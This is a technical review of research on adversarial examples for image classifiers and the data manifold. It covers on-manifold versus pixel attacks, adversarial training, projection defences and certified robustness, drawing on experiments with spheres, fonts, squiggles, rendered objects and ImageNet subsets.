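*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses very simple data. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3, both centered at the origin, so the class depends only on the distance from the origin.

A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The search for errors on the manifold used PGD with a different projection, which rescaled the point to its original length after each step. This put the point back on its own sphere and so preserved its class.

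The search still found errors, which on the inner sphere were an average of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors are too rare to find by testing random points, yet a typical point is much closer to an error than to any other point in a large random sample.

A simpler network helps to explain how this can happen. It squares its hidden units and adds them up, and after a suitable rotation of the input its rule is to answer "outer sphere" whenever

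α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + α₅₀₀x₅₀₀² > 1

The rule is perfect only if every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the αs were outside this range, but the network made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point spreads its length almost evenly over the 500 coordinates, so the sum depends mostly on the average α, and values that are too high cancel values that are too low.

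Suppose half of the αs are 1.1 and the other half are 0.5. Every α is wrong, but their average of 0.8 works for both spheres, and the rule would misclassify fewer than one in 10²⁵ random points on the inner sphere. But a search can move a point along the sphere so that more of its length lies in the coordinates where α is 1.1, and a step of about 0.36 is enough to cause an error.

With 50 million training points, the same network learned a perfect rule. But when Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect rule, the search could find errors again after 1,000 training steps. The loss is an average over random points, so the network can lower it by becoming more confident on typical points while making errors on very rare ones.

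### How the error rate limits the distance

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that, for any classifier of these spheres, the share μ of the inner sphere that it misclassifies limits how far a typical point can be from the nearest error.

The best arrangement is to gather them into a cap, meaning all the points beyond a certain height in one direction. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/√n. A cap that holds a share μ of the sphere therefore begins at a height of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability μ. Since nearly all points are close to height 0, this is also roughly their average distance to the cap:

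average distance to the nearest error ≲ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, and √500 is 22.4, so the average distance can be at most about 0.10. Doubling that distance requires cutting the error rate to about 1 in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. For every network that made enough errors for its error rate to be estimated, the average distance was close to this limit. The network that made no errors on 20 million points had an average distance of 0.18, which is shorter than its accuracy requires, since even an error rate of 1 in 10 million would allow 0.23.

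How much does this tell us about images? The spheres have 499 dimensions, while Pope and colleagues' estimates for common image collections range from 7 to 43. On a sphere of about 20 dimensions, the same formula allows an average distance of 0.52 at a 1% error rate, more than a third of the typical distance between two random points. The search itself also did worse in fewer dimensions. The average distance to an error was about 0.7 in 100 dimensions, and the search found no errors at all in the lower dimensions tested, from 10 to 90. (Errors may still exist there.)

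Gilmer and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST by inventing a set of errors consisting of all images beyond a threshold in the direction in which the digits vary most. The set contains 1% of the digits, but its average distance from a digit is 6.59. A real convolutional network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, yet its errors were only 1.3 away on average. Errors therefore don't have to be that close at this error rate. A second invented set, in a direction in which digits barely vary, contained 0.01% of them and was only 0.084 away. This fits Tanay and Griffin's account, in which decision boundaries tilt along directions in which the data vary little.

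*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) derives a similar limit on robustness for any data that a smooth generator can produce from random codes. Existing classifiers are less robust than this limit allows. The paper also argues that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very large code. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

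### Letters that leave their surface at a right angle

Stutz and colleagues made a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold has far fewer dimensions. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, drawn at 28 by 28 pixels. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter by random amounts. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image, so the images form a six-dimensional surface. The program is differentiable and can serve as a perfect generator.

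To test whether ordinary adversarial examples leave this surface, they measured how far each one was from it. They kept the letter and typeface fixed and adjusted the six numbers by gradient descent until the redrawn letter was as close as possible to the altered image. The closest letter was almost always the original, so the distance to the surface was about equal to the length of the perturbation. The perturbation was therefore nearly perpendicular to the surface.

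They repeated the measurement on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits. The true surface is unknown there, so they approximated it by a flat subspace through the original image and 50 of its nearest neighbours. Ordinary adversarial examples again left the subspace almost perpendicularly and were clearly farther from it than examples from a latent-space search.

However, random noise would pass this test too, for the same reason as in Shamir and colleagues' experiment. In 784 dimensions, a random vector's distance from a given six-dimensional plane is about 99.6% of its length, and its distance from a 50-dimensional subspace is about 97%. The measurements show that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but not that they tend toward perpendicular directions any more than noise does.

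Stutz and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. If a well-trained network's loss is constant along the manifold near an image, the loss can only increase in directions that leave the manifold, so its gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. But a constant loss would also rule out on-manifold adversarial examples nearby. A loss close to zero isn't enough to make the gradient perpendicular. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the classifier's log-odds multiplied by one minus its confidence in the right answer, so high confidence shrinks the tangent and normal parts equally and doesn't change the gradient's direction.

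### On-manifold attacks and test error

Stutz and colleagues then searched for adversarial examples along the surface. On FONTS they could use the true generator. For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA, they used their separate generators for each class, with ten-number codes for the digits and clothes.

They found on-manifold adversarial examples on all four datasets but describe them as significantly harder to obtain than ordinary ones. The number of examples in their comparison of distances on EMNIST gives a rough idea of the difference. They attacked 1,000 test images with the ordinary method and 2,500 with the latent one, but the comparison used 3,837 ordinary adversarial examples and only 667 on-manifold ones.

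Stutz and colleagues' main claim is that robustness to on-manifold attacks is essentially generalisation, the ability to label new data correctly. An on-manifold adversarial example is an input that could have occurred in the test set, so a classifier that gets it wrong has made an ordinary mistake. To test this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, five for each amount of data. On-manifold attacks succeeded less often as test error fell. The relationship was strong on FONTS and EMNIST. It was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, which they attribute to generated images that weren't close enough to real ones. It also appeared on CelebA, even though most of the altered faces weren't very realistic.

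Without adversarial training, more data improved the networks' accuracy but hardly changed how often ordinary pixel attacks succeeded. For fully connected networks, these attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time whatever the test error. More data did make attacks along the manifold less successful, which suggests that the two kinds of attack exploit different weaknesses.

The claim also suggests a way to improve accuracy. On-manifold adversarial training looks for the most difficult nearby code of each training image and trains the classifier on the result:

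minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(f(g(zᵢ + ζ)), yᵢ)

Half of each training batch remained unaltered. On FONTS, this training reduced the test error considerably, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and nearly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator was worse. Training on the most damaging shifts, rotations and other simple transformations restored the benefit on both datasets, and worked better than training on random transformations. None of these methods made the networks more robust to pixel attacks.

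When Stutz and colleagues used one generator for all classes instead of separate ones, some altered digits became real members of another class, even though the team had cut the limit on the code change from 0.3 to 0.1. Training on those images with their old labels made the networks slightly less accurate than ordinary training did.

The link between test error and on-manifold attacks seems to contradict the result on the spheres, where an attack succeeded against a network with no measurable test error. The number of dimensions can explain most of the difference. A grid with ten values for each of six dimensions has a million images, so a large random test can cover much of a six-dimensional surface, and an attack can find few errors that the test would miss. In 499 dimensions, the same grid would have 10⁴⁹⁹ points. A random test would cover practically none of them, but following a gradient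 can still lead to a rare error.

### Curves with a label that can be recomputed

In FONTS, each letter has its own surface, and the surfaces don't meet, but those of real classes do. A hastily written 7, for example, can be indistinguishable from a 1. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, designed a task with a true boundary that a search can cross. Each image in their Squiggles dataset is a drawing of a curve, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself.

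The program adds up 300 sine waves with random amplitudes, frequencies and phases, which takes 1,200 numbers. It marks 100 points along the resulting curve and draws them as a 60-by-60-pixel picture. A geometry routine checks whether the line through the points crosses itself. The picture depends only on the 200 coordinates of those points, so the data manifold has at most 200 dimensions, and probably far fewer that matter, because the curves are smooth.

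The points determine the label, so Kindermans and Staats could recompute it after every attack. They counted an altered curve as an error only if the classifier mislabeled the new curve. They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million pictures, about 55 times as many as ImageNet has, without repeating any. The network reached 98.75% accuracy, compared with 89.35% when trained on only about 33,000 pictures.

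| Test | 60 by 60 pixels | 120 by 120 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.75% | 99.59% |
| Most successful latent-space attack | 94.8% | 98.62% |
| Pixel attack, L2 limit 0.15 | 12.86% | – |
| The same pixel attack, after training with noise | 92.84% | 96.50% |
| Pixel attack, L2 limit 0.30, after training with noise | – | 88.52% |

On the smaller pictures, the latent-space attack raised the error rate from 1.25% to 5.2%, about fourfold. The pixel attack raised it about seventyfold, with an average change of less than one brightness step out of 255. Larger pictures made the network more accurate and more robust along the manifold, but more vulnerable to pixel attacks. More pixels make a crossing easier to see without adding new ways for the curve to vary, but they add directions that leave the manifold.

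The 94.8% figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Kindermans and Staats tried nine limits on the change to the code, from 0.01875 to 4.8, and the attack lowered accuracy most at 0.075. A larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does, so a perfect search would never do worse with a larger limit. Their search did worse because it kept raising the loss for the original label. With a large limit, it often went past the errors and across the true boundary, where the classifier's new answer was correct, or it changed the curve into one that was easier to classify. A search that stopped at the first genuine error would probably have found more of them, but 94.8% is still far above 12.86%.

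If pixel attacks work by leaving the manifold, training on pictures around the manifold should stop them. Kindermans and Staats tested this by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to the training pictures, which moves a picture about 32 times as far as the pixel attack does. Accuracy under attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. They warn that covering the space around the manifold becomes harder as the number of pixels grows, because there is much more of it. Earlier experiments with noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet produced much smaller gains.

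### Which curves the network gets wrong

The title of Kindermans and Staats' paper refers to the kind of mistake that remains. They estimated each curve's difficulty by measuring how far its code has to move before the true label changes. They used the gradients of a second network, trained on curves from a different formula, so that the errors of the network under study would not influence the measurement.

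About 6% of ordinary curves were within the smallest tested distance of the true boundary, compared with 53% of the curves that the network misclassified without any attack. Errors from latent-space attacks were closer to the boundary than ordinary curves, but not as close as the errors made without an attack. Many of them look ambiguous, with a loop that only just touches itself. Errors from pixel attacks had a similar spread of distances to ordinary curves, so under these attacks the network would miss a large, obvious crossing. After the network was trained with noise, the few remaining errors from pixel attacks were also mostly on difficult curves.

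This supports a stronger form of Stutz and colleagues' claim. On-manifold attacks become rarer as test error falls, and they also tend to find the same sort of input that causes test errors. There were some exceptions relatively far from the true boundary, which Kindermans and Staats think non-robust features might explain.

### Rendered objects

In other experiments with a known manifold, on-manifold errors are much more common. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, used computer graphics to make about half a million pictures of objects from 11 categories. Ten numbers describe the camera and eleven describe each of the one to four lights, so the pictures of one object form a surface of 21 to 54 dimensions. The true class of each picture is the category of its object.

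The search over camera or light settings used an evolutionary method, which needs no gradients and works much like Dolatabadi and colleagues' search. It stayed within the range used in training. For 71% of the pictures that a ResNet18 classified correctly, the search found a nearby error by moving the camera, with an average change of 1.83% of the available range.

| Network | Test accuracy | Errors found by moving the camera | Errors found by changing the light |
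|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Truly Shift Invariant Network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |

These networks are far less accurate than the one that classified squiggles. If a network mislabels a quarter of random views, a search that tries many views close to a correct one should often find an error. The attack's success also falls almost steadily as test accuracy rises, as Stutz and colleagues would predict. However, nobody checked whether people could recognise the objects in the misclassified pictures, even though a chair seen from directly below still counts as a chair under this definition.

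Madan and colleagues instead think that in high-dimensional spaces most data lie close to the true boundary between classes, so a learned boundary that is slightly off causes errors near almost every input. Their main evidence comes from artificial data in which every coordinate lies between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. Networks with over 99% accuracy had an error near practically every test point until the training set became very large. Making the networks robust took almost 100 times as much data in 100 dimensions as in 20, and in 500 dimensions 10 million points weren't enough.

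But these classes aren't close to each other. A classifier that averages the coordinates and compares the result with 15 makes no errors in either class. In 500 dimensions, a typical point of the first class is about 335 from that boundary and only about 183 from another random point of its own class. The networks' errors lie near the edge of the box that contains a class, not near the other class. They seem to result from how the networks learned, not from the classes being unavoidably close. Another result supports this explanation. The researchers retrained a robust network for 20 dimensions, changing one source of randomness at a time. The search succeeded on 8% of points with freshly drawn data, but on 99% with new initial weights.

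Adding errors to the training set didn't help in this experiment either. In 100 dimensions, Madan and colleagues added 20,000 of the errors they had found to 100,000 training points, and the search still succeeded every time. Stutz and colleagues' training worked on a surface with far fewer dimensions and kept generating new examples as the network changed.

*Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) obtains a known manifold in another way, by replacing photographs with a generator's output. Its dataset, OM-ImageNet, consists of pictures produced by a StyleGAN trained on ten broad ImageNet categories. Every picture has an exact code, and the textures and poses are much more varied than in letters or curves. But a GAN has no rule for working out the true class after the code changes, so the true labels of altered pictures remain uncertain even though the manifold is known.

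### Ordinary errors found by search

The studies agree that on-manifold adversarial examples exist, even when no generator is at fault, but not on how common they are.

| Data | Dimensions of the manifold | Errors without an attack | Result of an on-manifold search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 499 | None in 20 million | Errors at an average distance of 0.18 |
| Letters | 6 for each letter and typeface | Varied with the amount of training data | Success falls with the test error |
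| Squiggles | At most 200 | 1.25% | 5.2% errors |
| Rendered objects, ResNet18 | 21–54 | 25% | Errors near 71% of correctly classified pictures |

All of these adversarial examples are generalisation errors in the sense that the data distribution could have produced them. Test error is a good guide to how often the search succeeds for letters and rendered objects, but not for spheres, where a random sample can miss errors that lie close to every point. Image collections have dimensions closer to those of the letters and rendered objects, so the sphere result is less likely to apply to photographs.

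The count also depends on what it means to preserve the true class. Stutz and colleagues require only that the original label remain the most probable one. They dispute a well-known argument by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness conflict, because the attacker in that argument's example changes the inputs' most probable class. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, set a stricter condition, calling an attack consistent only if it leaves the true score unchanged, so that the input comes no closer to the true boundary.

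For a linear classifier with weight vector w and a true rule that is also linear, a consistent attack of L2 size ε exists exactly when

ε · ‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w · x|

where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to the true weights. Only this part can change the prediction without changing the true score. A classifier that points in exactly the right direction has no such part and can't be attacked in this way.

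For Gaussian data in 500 dimensions, scaled so that inputs have a length of about 1, a classifier with a 1% error rate has weights 1.8° away from the true ones. Vilucchio and colleagues' formula implies that a step of 0.1 can change the prediction for about 97% of inputs if the true class doesn't matter, but that a consistent attack exists for only 5.6%. If the attack only has to leave the input on the correct side of the true boundary, I calculate that about 95% of inputs are still vulnerable. Almost all of those attacks move the input into the thin wedge between the true boundary and the learned one, so it ends up barely on the correct side.

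Kindermans and Staats counted errors by the looser rule, and many of the errors they found were curves that barely cross themselves or nearly do. Under the stricter rule, their latent-space attack would probably have succeeded even less often.

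## Attack and defence on image benchmarks

In the squiggles experiment, attacks along the manifold did far less damage than attacks on pixels. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, report the opposite for standard image sets, where on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones on both ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers. But the manifold of real images can only be approximated, and the comparison depends on how large each attack is allowed to be.

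### Latent PGD on four image sets

Xiao and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). The decoder receives the class label along with the code, which should keep the true class from changing. The codes have 10 numbers for MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10. They ran PGD separately on the code and on the pixels. Their ImageNet figures come from *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, which used a StyleGAN and ten broad categories of photographs.

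The table gives each network's accuracy under attack. "Trained" means adversarial training with pixel PGD.

| Data | Pixel limit | Latent limit | Ordinary, pixel PGD | Ordinary, latent PGD | Trained, pixel PGD | Trained, latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1 | 3.92% | 10.74% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.1 | 5.39% | 3.41% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.1 | 7.31% | 0.34% | 27.27% | 4.18% |
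| ImageNet, ten categories | 4/255 | 0.02 | 0.00% | 0.26% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

On ordinary networks, latent PGD was stronger for the two CIFAR sets, and pixel PGD was stronger for MNIST and ImageNet. The general conclusion that latent attacks are stronger therefore holds for only half of these networks. It holds for all four adversarially trained networks, but these had been trained against pixel PGD with the same limit used in the test. Their results show that this training didn't carry over to latent attacks, but they don't establish that latent attacks are inherently stronger.

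The size limits aren't comparable either. The pixel attack on CIFAR-10 can't change any value by more than 8/255, while nothing limits how far a latent step moves the pixels. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this distance can be large, and they chose the latent limits by looking at the quality of the generated images.

Their CIFAR-10 autoencoder was also weak, and small changes to its codes produced blurred pictures. Unlike Buzhinsky and colleagues, they don't report accuracy on unperturbed reconstructions, so some of latent PGD's success on CIFAR may come from reconstruction error.

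Giving the decoder the label also seems to make attacked digits easier to classify. An MNIST network trained on latent examples correctly labelled 98.63% of ordinary test digits but 99.66% of digits altered by a one-step latent attack, which is meant to cause errors. With the right class supplied, the decoder probably redraws untidy digits as more typical ones.

### Equal steps along principal directions

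Xiao and colleagues avoided most of these problems in another experiment, which gave both attacks the same L2 limit of 0.5. For each class, they calculated the principal directions of the training images, which are the eigenvectors of the images' covariance. They then restricted PGD to either the leading directions, along which the images vary most, or the trailing ones, along which they vary least.

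PGD reduced the accuracy of an ordinary Wide-ResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 to 5.27% when unrestricted, to 12% when restricted to the 500 leading directions, and to 22% when restricted to the 500 trailing directions. The leading directions are therefore somewhat more useful to an attacker than the trailing ones. Even a gradient pointing in a random direction would have about 40% of its length in any 500 of the 3,072 dimensions.

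Shamir and colleagues found that PGD works almost as well without its on-manifold component. This can be reconciled with the apparently contradictory result of Xiao and colleagues, because Shamir and colleagues compared 128 tangent directions with 2,944 normal ones, whereas Xiao and colleagues compared 500 with 500. A single leading direction can matter more than a single trailing one even if the trailing directions matter more in total because there are far more of them.

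The space spanned by the 500 leading directions is also larger than the manifold it approximates. Pope and colleagues estimated that the CIFAR-10 manifold has only 13 to 26 dimensions, and it is curved, while the space is flat. The flat space through the average car image approximately contains the average of any two car photographs, which looks like a double exposure. An attack can therefore stay in this space and still produce an image that doesn't look like an ordinary photograph.

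The figures for the adversarially trained network are harder to interpret. When attacks were restricted to 1,000 directions, its accuracy was 58.74% for one set of directions and 66.43% for the other. Xiao and colleagues argue that attacks along the leading directions reduced accuracy more, but their sentence gives the lower accuracy for the trailing ones. They also report 73.22% under unrestricted PGD. An unrestricted attacker can use any perturbation that a restricted one can, so a good unrestricted search should reduce accuracy to 58.74% or less. Either the settings differed or the unrestricted search was poor.

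### Why pixel training neglects the manifold

To explain the results, Xiao and colleagues analysed two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. They reflected one class onto the other, so that a single Gaussian describes all the data. The loss is the negative log-likelihood:

L(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + constant

Starting from the mean, a step of length s along a principal direction with variance λ adds s²/(2λ) to this loss. With s = 0.1, the increase is 0.005 if the variance is 1, but 50 if the variance is 0.0001. An attacker with a limit on pixel distance will therefore choose the directions with the least variance. If the data have no variance in some direction, any step along it makes the loss infinite.

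The generator in this model is linear, and a latent step of length s, by contrast, moves the image by s√λ. The loss then rises by s²/2 in every direction, so the attacker has no reason to prefer faint directions. The generator's singular values rescale the step in the same way as in the two-pixel example.

Suppose the attacker pays a penalty of c/2 times the squared length of the code change, and the data vary in q directions. The best latent attack raises the average loss by

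(q/2) · [ (c/(c − 1))² − 1 ]

which is about q/c when c is large. (The paper summarises this as q/c², which doesn't follow from its own formula.) On-manifold attacks can therefore raise the loss substantially when the data have many dimensions.

Xiao and colleagues also solved a slightly modified version of adversarial training. Training against pixel attacks multiplies the variance that the model assigns to each direction by

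½ + 1/(cλ) + √(¼ + 1/(cλ))

With c = 10, training against pixel attacks gives a factor of 1.19 for a direction with variance 1 and 13.7 for one with variance 0.01, so it prepares the model mainly for changes in low-variance directions. Training against latent attacks replaces cλ with c, so every direction gets the same factor of 1.19.

Trained networks followed the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Attacks on networks with pixel training added variance in the trailing directions, while attacks on networks with latent training added it in the leading ones.

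The analysis is less informative about how often attacks cause errors, because its loss measures how unusual a point is for its class, not whether the classifier mislabels it. The best latent attack moves each point away from its class mean by multiplying its deviation by c/(c − 1). For half of all points, this moves them away from the other class and makes an error less likely.

### Reconciling the image sets with the squiggles

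Latent attacks did much better on CIFAR than on the squiggles. Larger latent steps alone can't explain this, because Kindermans and Staats also allowed large changes to the latent code in their squiggle experiments. But their generator was exact, so blurred drawings couldn't add errors, and they recomputed the true class after every attack. The CIFAR attacks rely only on a conditional decoder to preserve the class.

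The classifiers also differed in accuracy. The squiggle network misclassified only 1.25% of new pictures, while Xiao and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified 8.2%. If on-manifold attacks mostly find ordinary mistakes, they should be more effective against less accurate networks, as they were with Madan and colleagues' rendered objects.

In both settings, a network's prior training affects how well it withstands each attack. Training on noisy pictures made the squiggle network almost as accurate under the pixel attack as under the latent one. Xiao and colleagues' networks are an extreme case, because adversarial training made them much less vulnerable to pixel attacks but left most of their vulnerability to latent ones.

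### Projecting inputs onto a generator's surface

Defences can also test whether the two weaknesses are distinct. If pixel attacks work by leaving the manifold, a defender could move every input back onto it before classifying. Defense-GAN does this for MNIST. It starts from several random codes, uses gradient descent to find the code z whose image g(z) is closest to the input, and classifies g(z) instead of the input. An attacker can't easily differentiate through this search, so ordinary PGD doesn't apply directly.

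*Defense-GAN* reported 96% accuracy under attack. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 55% by approximating the missing gradient. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019; first version 2017) then attacked Defense-GAN through the latent space.

They started with a search over pairs of codes. Suppose every input that the defence accepts lies within η of the generator's surface, and the attacker moves an image by at most ε. By the triangle inequality, the reconstructions of the original and altered images are at most 2η + ε apart. Any successful attack on the projected classifier must therefore appear as a solution to this problem:

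choose z and z′ to maximise L(f(g(z)), f(g(z′))), with ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

Here L measures how much the classifier's two outputs differ. If even the pair that maximizes L gets nearly the same output, no attack of size ε can change the output much, even if the defender's gradient descent finds a poor code. Jalal and colleagues call this attack "overpowered" because the attacker may choose both images instead of starting from a real one.

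For a gender classifier on CelebA, 93% of the image pairs that the attack found met the distance limit, and the classifier gave the two images different labels in 57% of those. None of these pairs fooled the complete defence. When the defence projected g(z), it recovered a slightly different code, and the error disappeared.

To break Defense-GAN on real MNIST digits, they changed the search. Instead of a free pair, they looked for a single code z whose image is close to a given test digit x:

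‖g(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

The attack averaged the classifier's loss over 100 noisy copies of g(z), so that the classifier would still err if the projection was inexact. It reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% when the defence used Athalye and colleagues' settings, with 20,000 steps of gradient descent per input. With the 200 steps used by Defense-GAN's developers, the projection varies more from run to run, and the accuracy was 5%.

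The attack succeeds because g(z) is already on the generator's surface. Projection removes the part of a perturbation that lies off the surface, so here it has nothing to remove. Some of the digits may really have changed class, though, because the limit as written allows an L2 distance of about 4.0. That is more than the average distance at which Shamir and colleagues' on-manifold PGD changed a digit's label.

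Jalal and colleagues also used the pairs for training. They started with an MNIST classifier trained on PGD examples with an L2 limit of 1.5. In each round, they found 50 pairs of codes, took one gradient step to make the classifier's answers to each pair agree, and then ran five epochs of PGD training. After about ten rounds, accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 89.93% to 96.26%. With a limit of 2.5, accuracy was 95.21%, compared with 76.09% for PGD training alone.

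These gains are surprisingly large for about 500 pairs. Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs move the classifier away from a poor solution, so that further PGD training finds a better one. The gains may instead arise because the new classifier's gradients are less useful to PGD. Accuracy barely fell when the limit grew by two thirds, and stronger attacks might find more errors.

### Training against one attack or both

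Adversarial training tests more directly whether pixel and latent attacks exploit the same weakness. If they do, training against one should protect against the other. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* tests every combination of training and test attack on OM-ImageNet, its dataset of StyleGAN reconstructions of photographs, with 69,480 training and 7,200 test images. Because the test images come from the generator, reconstruction error can't contribute to the latent attack's success.

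The paper proposes Dual Manifold Adversarial Training, or DMAT, which adds the two worst-case losses for each image:

max over ‖δ‖∞ < ε of L(f(g(w) + δ), y) + max over ‖ζ‖∞ < η of L(f(g(w + ζ)), y)

Here w is the image's code, ε is 4/255 and η is 0.02. Training used five steps of each attack, and testing used fifty. All the classifiers are ResNet-50s.

| Training | No attack | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD |
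|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel PGD | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent FGSM | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% |
| Latent PGD | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both (DMAT) | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Latent training gave almost no protection against pixel attacks, and pixel training gave only a little against latent ones. Latent training also improved accuracy on unaltered images, as Stutz and colleagues found with letters, while pixel training slightly lowered it. DMAT kept nearly all of pixel training's protection against pixel attacks and about three quarters of latent training's protection against latent ones. The figures here are from the first version of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*. The published version uses StyleGAN's larger latent space, in which photographs are easier to reconstruct.

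Xiao and colleagues found the same separation with their autoencoders. On MNIST, latent training produced 96.78% accuracy under latent PGD but 2.11% under pixel PGD. Joint latent and pixel training produced 96.03% under latent PGD and 95.70% under pixel PGD. On CIFAR-10, joint training reached 28.54% under latent PGD and 49.77% under pixel PGD.

So the weaknesses are at least partly separate. However, the lack of protection doesn't prove that the manifold is what separates them, because adversarial training often fails against attacks it didn't include. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* also tried several attacks that none of the networks had met in training:

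| Training | Fog | Snow | Elastic | Gabor | JPEG | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel PGD | 19.76% | 46.39% | 50.32% | 50.43% | 10.23% | 41.98% |
| Latent PGD | 22.39% | 28.38% | 48.74% | 5.19% | 0.49% | 5.92% |
| Both (DMAT) | 31.78% | 51.19% | 56.09% | 51.61% | 14.31% | 51.36% |

The elastic attack warps the picture, the Gabor attack adds patterned noise, and the JPEG attack changes the image's compressed encoding. The pixel-trained network did almost as badly against the JPEG attack as against latent PGD, although JPEG artefacts are not natural variation. Latent training did better than pixel training against fog and almost as well against warping. Fog and warping both resemble changes that a generator might produce. Joint training did best against every attack in the table, beating the next best network by about 1 to 9 percentage points.

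The networks also worked on the original photographs, which don't lie exactly on StyleGAN's surface. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 74.72% on the reconstructions to 67.21% on the photographs, while DMAT's accuracy fell from 77.96% to 74.72%. Under pixel PGD, DMAT's accuracy was 34.63%, compared with 37.32% for pixel training alone.

### Anchored perturbations and transfer

If the manifold separates what networks have in common from what is peculiar to each, attacks that stay near it should transfer better. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, build an attack on this idea. They argue that ordinary PGD drifts off the manifold into regions where different networks' decision boundaries no longer agree. Their attack passes the altered image through an operator P before it reaches the source network S:

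δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇L(S(P(x + δ)), y)) )

This method has the same structure as Diff-PGD, but uses P in place of the diffusion model. It also learns a starting perturbation that works on several slightly altered copies of the source network.

With a ResNet-50 as the source and a pixel limit of 0.03, Liu and colleagues tested 16 combinations of existing attacks on 12 other networks. Their additions raised the average success rate from 22.52% to 39.28%. For plain PGD, the rate rose from 15.24% to 20.21% with P alone, to 20.04% with the learned starting point alone, and to 28.59% with both. All versions have the same pixel limit, so the comparison is fairer than the one for LTA.

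But the default P only resizes the image, which removes fine detail without using a learned manifold. Using a diffusion model as P added another 4 to 5 percentage points but took much more computation. A learned manifold may therefore help a little, but much of the improvement requires only smoother gradients. For plain PGD, the success rate nearly doubled on convolutional networks, from 22.22% to 43.42%, but rose only from 8.01% to 12.06% on transformers.

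### Certificates for changes along the data

All the accuracies so far are upper bounds. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee instead. It adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If that class comes up with probability at least p, where p is more than one half, then no change shorter than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The guarantee covers a ball, which extends equally far in every direction.

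In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) shape the noise to fit the data. They calculate the covariance of the 500 training images nearest to the input and draw noise with σ² times that covariance. The guarantee covers an ellipsoid that extends a distance r√λ along a principal direction with variance λ. On aligned face photographs, the noise changes smiles, hair and skin tone instead of adding speckle.

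Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee. For a classifier of smiles on CelebA with noise of σ = 0.02, ordinary smoothing scored 93% and manifold smoothing 92%. With σ = 0.5, the scores were 45% and 92%, and with σ = 1 they were 45% and 86%. The 45% doesn't show any ability to recognise smiles, because under that much noise the ordinary version labels every face as not smiling.

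The same value of σ can produce different amounts of noise, as Niazi and colleagues acknowledge. In one example, which used a network's internal representation instead of pixels, σ = 1 moved the input a distance of 90.27 with ordinary noise and only 5.15 with shaped noise. Their comparisons with equal amounts of noise still suggest that restricting noise to the local directions accounts for an important part of the benefit. They didn't retrain the networks on noisy images, and the main results cover only 100 test images.

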